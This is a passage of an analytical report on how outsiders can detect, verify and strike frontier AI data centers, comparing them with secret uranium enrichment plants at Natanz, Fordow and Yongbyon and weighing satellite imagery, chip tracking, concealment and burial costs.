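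Mistakes about the type of equipment can be worse. When the analysts first studied Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips pack more power into the same space.

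Coverage is weakest for sites below 100 MW. Many of these are never reported in the news, and together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's database covered only about 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025 and, by its central estimate, still covers less than half. Epoch AI has concentrated on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, so the rest may not be hard to find. Still, the database gives only a partial picture of where a country's AI chips are.

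### Two sites compared with official accounts

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two data centers whose owners had made public statements about them. One was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the company Khazna announced in October 2024. An image from the previous May already showed fenced construction yards and storage units. Another image, taken the day before Khazna announced that it had broken ground, showed that workers had marked out the perimeter and started to disturb the soil.

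Later statements did not match the images as well. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study. The company had also first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to complete only the initial phase, in December 2026. A rival would have learned more about progress from several months of images than from the press releases.

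The other site was Colossus in Memphis, an operating data center that the AI company xAI built before the larger Colossus 2. The analyst could identify its substations, turbines, generators and cooling equipment. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation, and the analyst inferred that another of about the same size would supply a similar amount, which the utility's later statements broadly confirmed. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. The analyst could therefore tell from the images that the site was very large, but could not estimate its power precisely.

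According to the study, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After local people complained, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and an image from October showed 12. The photographs showing 35 turbines came from a flight made specifically to photograph the site. A foreign government could not normally do that, but the study notes that satellite images would also have been good enough to count the turbines.

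The study finds satellite images more useful for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where the only visible activity may be a few vehicles. The images cannot show the chips inside, although pictures taken before the roof goes on may suggest how many rows of racks the building will hold. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use would be hard to determine from images. The two case studies partly rebut the claim about power, since their estimates were right to within a factor of two, but not the claims about the number and type of chips.

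### What thermal images add

A finished data center may stand idle while its owner waits for chips or a grid connection. An ordinary photograph will not show whether it is running, but a thermal image might. Bernstein tried this on a diffusion plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, using images from Landsat 5, an American satellite. Each pixel covered 120 by 120 meters, so even the plant's largest buildings filled only about nine pixels. Bernstein calculated that the roofs of an operating plant would be at least 5 °C warmer than the surrounding air, and usually 10 to 15 °C warmer.

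The plant's three main buildings stood out in both thermal images that Bernstein studied, from 1991 and 1994. Between those dates the operators shut down most of the equipment in one building, and its roof seemed cooler than the other two in the second image. The data were too uncertain for Bernstein to be sure that the shutdown was the reason. A steady wind of 15 miles per hour could lower the roof temperature by about 15 °C, and sunshine could raise it by nearly as much. The owner could also try to conceal the heat. Bernstein concluded that thermal images could prompt an inspection but not replace one.

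Commercial thermal images are now much sharper than Landsat 5's. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. One Landsat 5 thermal pixel covers the same area as nearly 1,200 pixels in that image. According to SatVu, the image shows which cooling units, transformers and parts of the site are active. A series of such images could show when a new building starts operating, which is hard to tell from construction alone. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that researchers try thermal imaging on AI data centers, and reports that SatVu launched another satellite with the same resolution in March 2026.

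The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, but its chips turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do. Thermal images can therefore show that a site is operating, but not whether it is mining bitcoin or running AI. Sharper images also don't reduce the effects of wind and sunshine.

Higher-resolution thermal images help less with centrifuge plants. Bernstein couldn't study these plants partly because even one with the capacity of a large diffusion plant would cover no more than one Landsat 5 pixel. At a resolution of 3.5 meters, the roof would fill many pixels, but it would still be about as warm as the roof of an ordinary commercial building. The Ajman data center's announced capacity is about 1,000 watts per square meter of its footprint, six times Wood and colleagues' figure for a centrifuge plant.

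### How much depends on permits and publicity

Some of this evidence would exist under any government. A gigawatt site has large cooling equipment and either heavy power lines or its own power station, which are visible from outside unless the owner hides them. Among the sites that Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from one year to 3.6 years, so a satellite would pass over many times before a site was finished. An enrichment program, by contrast, can put its centrifuges in an existing building.

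Finding a site depends much more on publicity. Epoch AI learns of most data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. It learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Its analysts then searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. They have also found sites by chance while studying others nearby. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even the largest data centers from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic.

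Permits can also show how many more buildings the owner plans, while an image shows only what is already there. Epoch AI also used them to test and adjust its cooling model, so the model's accuracy depends partly on American public records. The model should still work in other countries where builders use similar equipment, but outsiders would have fewer ways to catch a mistake like the one at Fairwater. Even within the United States, states and towns differ in what they publish, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports.

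Data centers in other countries can be harder to identify from outside, even when nobody is hiding them. In China, builders often put substations inside ordinary-looking rectangular buildings, and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, substations may be indoors to keep the equipment cool. Most of the public evidence that frontier data centers are easy to see comes from the United States, where companies advertise their projects to investors and file plans with local officials. China can read these documents too, so it can probably monitor American sites more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones.

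Governments also have far greater resources than Epoch AI. A recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars, which an intelligence service can afford much more easily than a nonprofit. A government can also learn a lot without any official cooperation. In the 1950s, Reeves used a censored photograph, scattered articles and a handful of balloon pictures to estimate the power supply of a secret plant to within about 10%, and he did it within eight months.

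But his result was more useful to the CIA than a similar figure for a data center would be to a rival today. A diffusion plant only enriched uranium, so analysts could estimate its output directly from its power use. A rival who knows an AI site's power can estimate, at best, how many calculations it can do. Epoch AI often cannot find out which company is using a data center, let alone for what, because AI developers' agreements with the owners are often secret.

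## Whether a state could hide a frontier cluster

Most owners of the largest AI sites advertise them, but a government that expected an attack would hide its own. The best evidence of how well hiding works comes from uranium enrichment plants. Iran and North Korea both built centrifuge plants in secret, and the world eventually learned of three of them, at Natanz, Fordow and Yongbyon.

### How three secret enrichment plants came to light

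In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. The group identified the right place but described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of the site and judged that it was probably meant for centrifuges. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant, with much larger halls under construction. Iran had been building there for about two years and had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s.

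Western intelligence agencies knew about Fordow years before the public did. Iran was digging the plant into a mountain on a Revolutionary Guard base near Qom. Commercial satellite images that the IAEA later reviewed showed work there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. American officials said afterward that they had watched the site for several years and had waited for strong evidence that it was an enrichment plant, since a tunnel on a military base could have had many other uses. In September 2009 Iran disclosed the plant in a letter to the IAEA, apparently because it had learned that Western agencies knew about it. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the plant's existence publicly. When inspectors arrived in October, Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges.

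Nobody outside North Korea had publicly identified its centrifuge plant at Yongbyon before the country showed it to three American visitors in November 2010. North Korea had put the machines in an old fuel-fabrication building, in a nuclear complex that foreign analysts photographed constantly. The visitors included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The guides told him that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, and that construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled inspectors, and ended a few days before the visit. At 50 to 240 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the centrifuges would draw about 50 to 220 kilowatts, no more than two or three racks of AI chips.

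Procurement evidence showed other governments that North Korea had an enrichment program, but not where it was. In 2003, for example, authorities intercepted a German shipment of aluminum tubes, suitable for centrifuge casings, on its way to North Korea.

As far as is publicly known, satellite images alone did not expose any of the three plants. At Natanz, an informant identified the site, satellite images showed the construction, and inspectors confirmed the plant's purpose from inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. The record is also biased toward successful detection, because it leaves out any plant that nobody has found.

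### How the signs fade as a cluster shrinks

Researchers usually measure AI sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations per second, and developers commonly get about half of that in training. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 calculations takes about 56 million chip-hours, which is a little over three weeks on 100,000 H100s or nearly eight months on 10,000. This doesn't count the experiments before the final run.

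*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what outsiders could see of facilities too small for any ranking of the largest sites.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
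| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar to 43% of American commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The threshold rests on one experiment, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But recognizing a data center in an image of the right place is easier than searching a whole country for one, and the program wasn't tested on disguised sites. They say that if a state actively concealed its facilities, nobody could rule out a hidden one of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents,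 although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

Amazon's New Carlisle site is about 100 times as large as the 10 MW threshold. Hiding a site that size is very different from hiding just enough chips to train one model slowly. A state racing a rival with several gigawatt sites would need to hide close to New Carlisle's capacity.

### Hiding places and the traces they leave

An ordinary industrial building may be the easiest disguise. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that the equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments and that nobody would notice the staff coming and going. The electricity use need not stand out either, because refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and many factories also draw power steadily day and night, as AI chips do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency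 mines with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW, so in the United States it could pass for a mine. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, so a large mine there would attract attention.

A state could also hide AI chips in a data center that supposedly does something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data center electricity use. The clue would be too much cooling for the size of the building. This clue would be weaker for a bigger building, because large buildings are more likely to have cooling towers anyway. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of the rest. Utility records could still show an unexplained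 load, but a rival would have to steal them, since the utility would answer to the government that was hiding the site.

A site with its own power station would not appear in grid records. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that can each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a set of dispersed sites, though not easily. However, generating power on site adds to the heat the site gives off. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so one that supplied 150 MW to a cluster would release about 300 MW of waste heat, on top of the 150 MW from the chips and their equipment. Gas turbines waste less, but they need a pipeline and give off hot exhaust.

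A government could also put a cluster on a military base, where it can keep aircraft and inspectors away and has a ready excuse for secrecy. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist inspections of data centers that run classified networks, whether or not they contain AI chips. But a base can't hide large-scale construction from satellites, and foreign intelligence agencies already watch bases closely. Fordow is on a military base, which kept inspectors out for a while but didn't keep the site secret from Western governments.

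The sea would hide a finished cluster better than any of these. Teague and colleagues consider 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 MW in total. They estimate how much the pods would warm the water above them:

Temperature rise = power / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

If a 200 MW cluster is 100 meters wide and warms a layer of seawater 10 meters deep, a current of about 0.17 meters per second would keep the temperature rise to 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. Microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometers, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

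Building and maintaining the underwater pods would be much harder to conceal. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster would need. Technicians would also need access to the chips for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Operators could install spare equipment instead of repairing every fault, but this would be very expensive. Microsoft ran a pod with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, for two years, but it drew only 240 kilowatts. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised building on land.

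Scher and Thiergart worry most about a state splitting the work among many sites. Their example is a training run shared by 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little for satellite images to identify it reliably. Splitting the work only helps if developers can train a frontier model across so many sites. It would also involve more builders, technicians and network connections, each of which could expose the project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. That conclusion assumes an international agreement under which governments already monitor chips, so it applies less to a rival working alone.

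All of these schemes depend on people who could reveal them. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named in their technical papers: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. A government could use a smaller group, vet its members and limit what each of them knows. It will also need fewer researchers as AI does more of the research, but it would still need people to install the chips and keep them running.

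### Counting chips instead of looking for buildings

Much of the IAEA's routine work is accounting. For each nuclear facility, inspectors take the amount of uranium at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The difference is called material unaccounted for. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount in one bomb.

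Scher and Thiergart want governments to track AI chips from the factory. They think this would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000. Tracking is practical because fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips, and one company, TSMC, produces almost all of the most advanced ones. Chips are also easier to account for than uranium gas, which inspectors have to weigh and sample.

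Chips that companies sold before anyone kept track of them make a hidden cluster harder to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten find that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Even when investigators know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is.

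The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips from the size of the sites and the manufacturers' customer records, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an article about the group's proposal for an agreement between the two countries. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the same proposal, say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that governments could declare. If 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips stayed missing, about 300,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Together they could do a 10^26 training run in about eight days if they were as fast as H100s. But they would matter much less if they were split among hundreds of owners with a few racks each.

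These percentages are estimates of the share of chips that two cooperating governments could find. They don't measure the chance that one government could find another's secret data center, which is probably lower. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that what a state could achieve through active concealment remains very uncertain.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite existing export controls, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If those were all H100s and China put them in one place, they would need about 1 GW and would be nearly impossible to hide. If the chips are spread among many buyers, the evidence is mostly in paperwork. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes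 bought as part of larger contracts. It also identified 50 shipments that reached China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These findings account for only a tiny part of the estimated total.

Crouse (2025), citing Reuters, reports in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* that US authorities hid location trackers in some server shipments, usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Chips could also report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a chip replies to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server. Anyone who extracted the chip's cryptographic key could fake the replies, and current chips may not be secure enough to prevent that.

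An attacker without the target's cooperation would have only part of this information. The United States can ask Nvidia for customer records but can't ask a Chinese factory for them. The accounts would also have to become stricter over time. A bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did in 1945, but Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. Work that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would then need about 1,000 two years later. A number of missing chips that seems harmless today could be enough to train a dangerous model in a few years.

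### Telling what a site is for

American officials could see the tunnels at Fordow before they could prove what Iran meant to do there. An analyst who finds a data center faces a similar problem. Even seeing the equipment inside may not reveal its purpose, because the same chips can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. Testing the owner's public products would not help much, since a secret project need not release any.

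A cluster's pattern of electricity use is a partial clue to what it is doing. Baker and colleagues think the pattern may distinguish training AI models from everyday use of them, but not a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this method would work against a state that was trying to mislead the observer. They think it might become feasible if inspectors got temporary access to the code and could learn what pattern each kind of work produces. The measurements would also have to come from meters at the site, which a hostile state would not allow.

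Inspectors inside the building could do much more. Baker and colleagues describe a method they call compute accounting, in which the owner declares every large job and inspectors check whether the declared jobs explain all the work the chips have done. Inspectors can repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

The accounts of chip use would have to be very accurate. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a 10^26 FLOP training run would use about 6% of them, so an error of that size could hide a whole frontier model. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring from outside the chips will leave significant error, and suggest that it suits situations where a small undeclared share of computing would do little harm.

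Inspectors could instead limit what the chips can do. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The site could then serve customers but would be inefficient for training a large model. Inspectors would need cameras or regular visits, because the owner could remove the limit after they left. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware and building a data center that both sides could check.

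The purpose of an enrichment plant can be just as unclear, but inspectors can measure how far its owner has enriched the uranium. They wipe surfaces inside the plant with cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in the particles they collect. In January 2023 inspectors took samples at Fordow, where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60%, and the laboratory found particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. Samples can mislead inspectors for a time. In 2003 they found highly enriched particles at Natanz, and it took two years for the IAEA to be mostly satisfied that the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan.

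Sampling uranium residue gave other governments a physical measurement that Iran could not easily falsify, though it could not reveal what Iran intended to do with its uranium. Chips leave no comparable residue, so once a training run ends and the chips start on something else, the evidence consists of files and logs, which the owner can delete or alter unless inspectors have secured copies.

Accepting inspections also creates a risk for a state, because a list of its data centers could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were despite the same risk. However, both had weapons that could survive an attack. Iran had no such weapons, and it suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its declared enrichment plants in June 2025. A government that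 feared strikes on its AI sites might also refuse inspectors, leaving its rivals to rely on satellites, informants and stolen records.

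## How far each can be buried or reinforced

A government that cannot hide a site can still try to protect it with rock, soil or concrete. A thick cover absorbs much of the blast from a bomb, and hard rock protects far better than the same depth of soil. The heaviest American conventional bomb, the GBU-57, can go a few hundred feet through earth or clay but probably only a few dozen feet through harder rock, according to Scientific American's *Ancient geology could insulate Iran’s nuclear centrifuges from bombing*. Burial also stops satellites from seeing inside, but it does not protect against hackers or disloyal staff.

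Nobody can seal an underground plant completely, because people and equipment have to get in, electricity and data have to arrive through cables, and heat has to get out. An attacker who can't reach the halls might still cut them off for a time. The size of these connections depends mostly on how much power the plant uses, which differs greatly between enrichment plants and training clusters.

### Natanz, Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain

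Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, is the shallowest of its three best-known underground nuclear sites. It has three large underground buildings, two of them designed to hold 50,000 centrifuges, according to *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)*, a page by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022) reports that the centrifuge halls are only eight meters below the surface. Builders can reach that depth by digging a pit, putting up an ordinary concrete building and covering it with earth. The plant began partial operation in February 2007, after about six years of work.

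Iran told inspectors that it chose Fordow because Natanz was under threat. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran said that it had prepared protected sites for various organizations and gave this one to its atomic energy agency in the second half of 2007 so that enrichment could continue if Natanz was attacked. The plant had room for 16 cascades, or about 3,000 centrifuges, and Iran planned to start it in 2011. Fordow is reportedly at least 80 meters deep, while the American GBU-57 bomb can reportedly penetrate 60 meters, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*. American bombs probably still damaged the centrifuges there in June 2025.

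Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometers south of Natanz, may be deeper still. Iran announced the project in 2020 as a replacement for an above-ground centrifuge assembly workshop at Natanz that an explosion had wrecked. Analysts put the tunnels 80 to 100 meters down, but CSIS warns that these estimates are uncertain. They are based on the amount of rock piled outside, and a tunnel produces the same amount whether it slopes up, slopes down or runs level. CSIS describes the mountain's rock as granite, while Scientific American describes it as andesite, a hard volcanic rock, with bands of limestone.

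Iran has never let the IAEA into Pickaxe Mountain. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2026 that satellite images showed movement around the site but that inspectors did not know what was happening inside (Ynet, *IAEA detects new activity at Iran's fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site*, 2026). CSIS found more activity on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year, and thinks workers have mostly finished digging and are now fitting out the interior. CSIS doubts that the site can enrich uranium yet.

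All three sites suit centrifuges because a useful plant is small. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* calculates that 3,000 of Iran's oldest machines could make 12 to 14 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a year, even on pessimistic assumptions. The institute considers that almost enough for one crude bomb, but Holdren allows 25 kilograms, about twice as much. Fordow's machines need about 3,000 square meters of floor. Wood and colleagues give a figure of 160 watts per square meter for a typical centrifuge plant, and at that rate Fordow's machines would release about half a megawatt of heat.

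### Getting the heat out

Water is the most practical way to carry heat out of a tunnel. The amount needed depends on how much the water warms up on its way through:

Water flow = heat / (heat capacity of water × temperature rise)

Fresh water has a heat capacity of 4.18 megajoules per cubic meter per degree Celsius (Teague et al.), so each cubic meter carries away about 42 megajoules if it warms by 10 °C.

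| Source of heat | Heat | Water flow |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge hall the size of Fordow | 0.5 MW | 12 liters per second |
| Larger centrifuge hall | 1 MW | 24 liters per second |
| Large AI cluster | 1 GW | 24 cubic meters per second |
| Colossus 2 | 1.7 GW | 41 cubic meters per second |

At walking pace, 24 liters of water a second fits in a pipe 15 centimeters wide, while 24 cubic meters a second needs a tunnel almost five meters across and another to take the warm water away. Letting the water warm by 20 °C would halve the larger flow, but only a river, a large lake or the sea could supply even that much.

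Evaporative cooling needs much less water. Each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a 1 GW site would lose roughly 0.4 cubic meters of water a second, or 36,000 cubic meters a day. But it requires cooling towers, which only work in the open air. Cooling with air alone would be harder underground. A cubic meter of air warmed by 10 °C carries only about 12 kilojoules of heat, so the site would need some 83,000 cubic meters of air a second. Even with air moving at 10 meters a second, the intake shafts would need a combined opening larger than a soccer field.

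The owner could try storing the heat underground during an attack. All the heat from a 1 GW cluster would warm a reservoir of a million cubic meters, equal to 400 Olympic pools, by 30 °C in about 35 hours. A small centrifuge plant, which might release about 100 kilowatts, would take 40 years to warm it by the same amount.

Electrical equipment is easier to bury than cooling equipment, but a power station is not. Gas turbines and diesel engines need air and have to release exhaust. A nuclear reactor does not, but one that supplied 1 GW to a buried cluster would add about 2 GW of waste heat, tripling the required flow of cooling water to 72 cubic meters a second.

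A frontier cluster would therefore need large cooling equipment, water intakes or ventilation openings at the surface, however deep its chips were. Burial could still be worthwhile because it could protect the more expensive part of the site. By Epoch AI's rule, the servers and networks cost about twice as much as everything else there. If an attack destroyed the cooling equipment but not the chips, the cluster would have to stop until the cooling was working again.

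### What a buried cluster would cost

In their case against burial, Hendrycks and colleagues write that construction can take three to five times as long as for a standard data center, adding several years, and that total spending would reach "several hundreds of billions" of dollars. They also write that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small installation, and that a tenfold expansion later would be prohibitively difficult. They cite no source for the time and cost figures and show no calculation.

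Independent engineering estimates for a buried AI cluster are scarce. The closest is from Larry Hall, who owns a Kansas company that builds and sells bunkers and so has an interest in making them sound affordable. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), Hall says a nuclear-hardened underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as one above ground. He expected construction to take more than three years, versus one and a half to three above ground. That is at most a little over twice as long, well short of three to five times. But Hall's customers mostly want buildings smaller than a city block, and his price excludes energy, cooling and servers.

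Most of a cluster's cost is chips, so doubling the cost of the building raises the total by less than half. The table starts from Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and increases only the $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works.

| Cost of buildings and utilities, compared with the surface | Total per gigawatt of IT power | Size of cluster that $300 billion would buy |
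|---|---|---|
| The same | $38 billion | 7.9 GW |
| Twice | $50 billion | 6.0 GW |
| Five times | $86 billion | 3.5 GW |
| Ten times | $146 billion | 2.1 GW |

A total of several hundred billion dollars looks too high for a cluster the size of today's largest, unless underground works cost well over ten times as much as surface works. That total is reasonable for a 6 GW cluster, but the same cluster would cost $228 billion above ground. At Hall's ratio, burial would add $72 billion, or about a third. These totals depend on the surface cost, which the investment firm Bernstein put at about $35 billion per gigawatt and Nvidia at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). With Nvidia's figures, a project would reach $300 billion at 5 or 6 GW without burial.

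Iran's experience gives more support to the claim about time. Workers began building Pickaxe Mountain in late 2020 and were still building in 2026. Fordow was due to take about four years from 2007, even though the site had already been prepared. Neither is a close guide to how fast the United States or China could build, since Iran was under sanctions and had little reason to hurry before 2025. But a gigawatt site would need far more space than either. The fastest surface sites that Epoch AI tracks reach 1 GW in about a year, so even three years of tunneling would fit the range that Hendrycks and colleagues give.

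At its recent pace, the record for IT power at a single site would grow about twelvefold in three years, so a state that started digging halls for a 1 GW cluster today might finish them when its rivals were running 12 GW or more. It could install newer and faster chips in the same halls, but it could not easily raise their limit on power and cooling. To stay at the frontier, it would have to dig for the cluster it expected to need later, which would take longer and cost more. The difficulty of expanding seems to be the strongest part of the argument against burial, and it doesn't depend on either of the unsupported figures.

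### Underground data centers today

Companies have long run computers in caves, mines and old shelters. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes one data center about 100 feet below Stockholm, in a 1943 civil defense shelter, and another in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Most such projects reuse existing underground spaces. Miller calls the approach expensive and notes that it doesn't work everywhere.

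The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway shows how large an underground data center can be in a good location. It opened in 2017 in a former olivine mine beside a fjord and has up to 120,000 square meters of floor in 75 halls, about 40 times the floor area that Fordow's centrifuges need. Baxtel, a data center information site, reports that it has 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW under construction, and that most of the caverns are still empty. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* puts its potential capacity at up to 200 MW.

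| Stage at Lefdal | Power | Share of Colossus 2's IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 37 MW | 3% |
| With capacity under construction | 80 MW | 6% |
| Full potential | 200 MW | 16% |

Lefdal avoids two of the biggest costs of going underground because miners had already removed the rock and the fjord supplies water at about 8 °C. Its operator told Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* that using the mine costs only 40% to 50% as much as building above ground. The company is describing its own product, but its account shows that Hall's doubling isn't a fixed rule. The mine has 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each on one level, according to BeBeez, a financial news site. A 1 GW cluster would need about 133 of them and, at the density Lefdal would have at full capacity, roughly five mines of its size. Racks of the newest chips could fit into much less space.

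When the operator raised its power supply from 20 to 80 MW, it also put the transformers in separate halls inside the mountain to keep out intruders and drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. The regional grid that feeds them is still outside.

Underwater data centers get rid of heat more easily but are even smaller. Teague and colleagues report that the Chinese company Highlander opened one off Shanghai in May 2026 that was running at 2.3 MW, with a planned capacity of 24 MW. They also cite the 2022 Nord Stream gas pipeline explosions as evidence that saboteurs can reach large seabed structures without being easily identified.

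The strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 made the industry talk about bunkers, but they seem to have changed few plans. Jones found that few companies were building underground. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that the Gulf states are going ahead with a huge expansion of AI infrastructure even though data centers there have become repeated targets. The cheapest bunker Hall's company has quoted would cost $45 million and cover 54,000 square feet. At the density Lefdal could reach, it would hold about 8 MW of equipment. A bunker of that size could protect a bank's records or a copy of a model's weights, but it could not hold enough chips to train a frontier model.

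### Protecting a site above ground

An owner who can't bury a cluster can still make it harder to damage. Many data centers already have blast-proof windows, reinforced doors, vehicle barriers and guards. John Bekisz, a security consultant who works with data centers, told Jones that owners had worried mainly about car bombs and smuggled explosives and that missiles had "not been the top priority". These measures would help against small attacks and flying debris, but a direct hit could damage even a purpose-built bunker. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* cites a physicist who said that a missile landing within about 1,000 feet could damage a bunker 200 feet underground with nine-foot concrete walls.

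Reinforcement is also easier to design into a new building than to add to an old one. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that adding protection to the largest existing sites would take significant time and money, and that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in other regions. Keeping copies protects a model's weights but not the chips.

Spare cooling units, transformers and network links let a cluster keep running after it loses some of them. Data centers already have spares for ordinary breakdowns, which happen one at a time, but an attack can destroy a machine and the spare next to it. Owners could place spares farther from the machines they back up, but this would require more land and longer pipes and cables.

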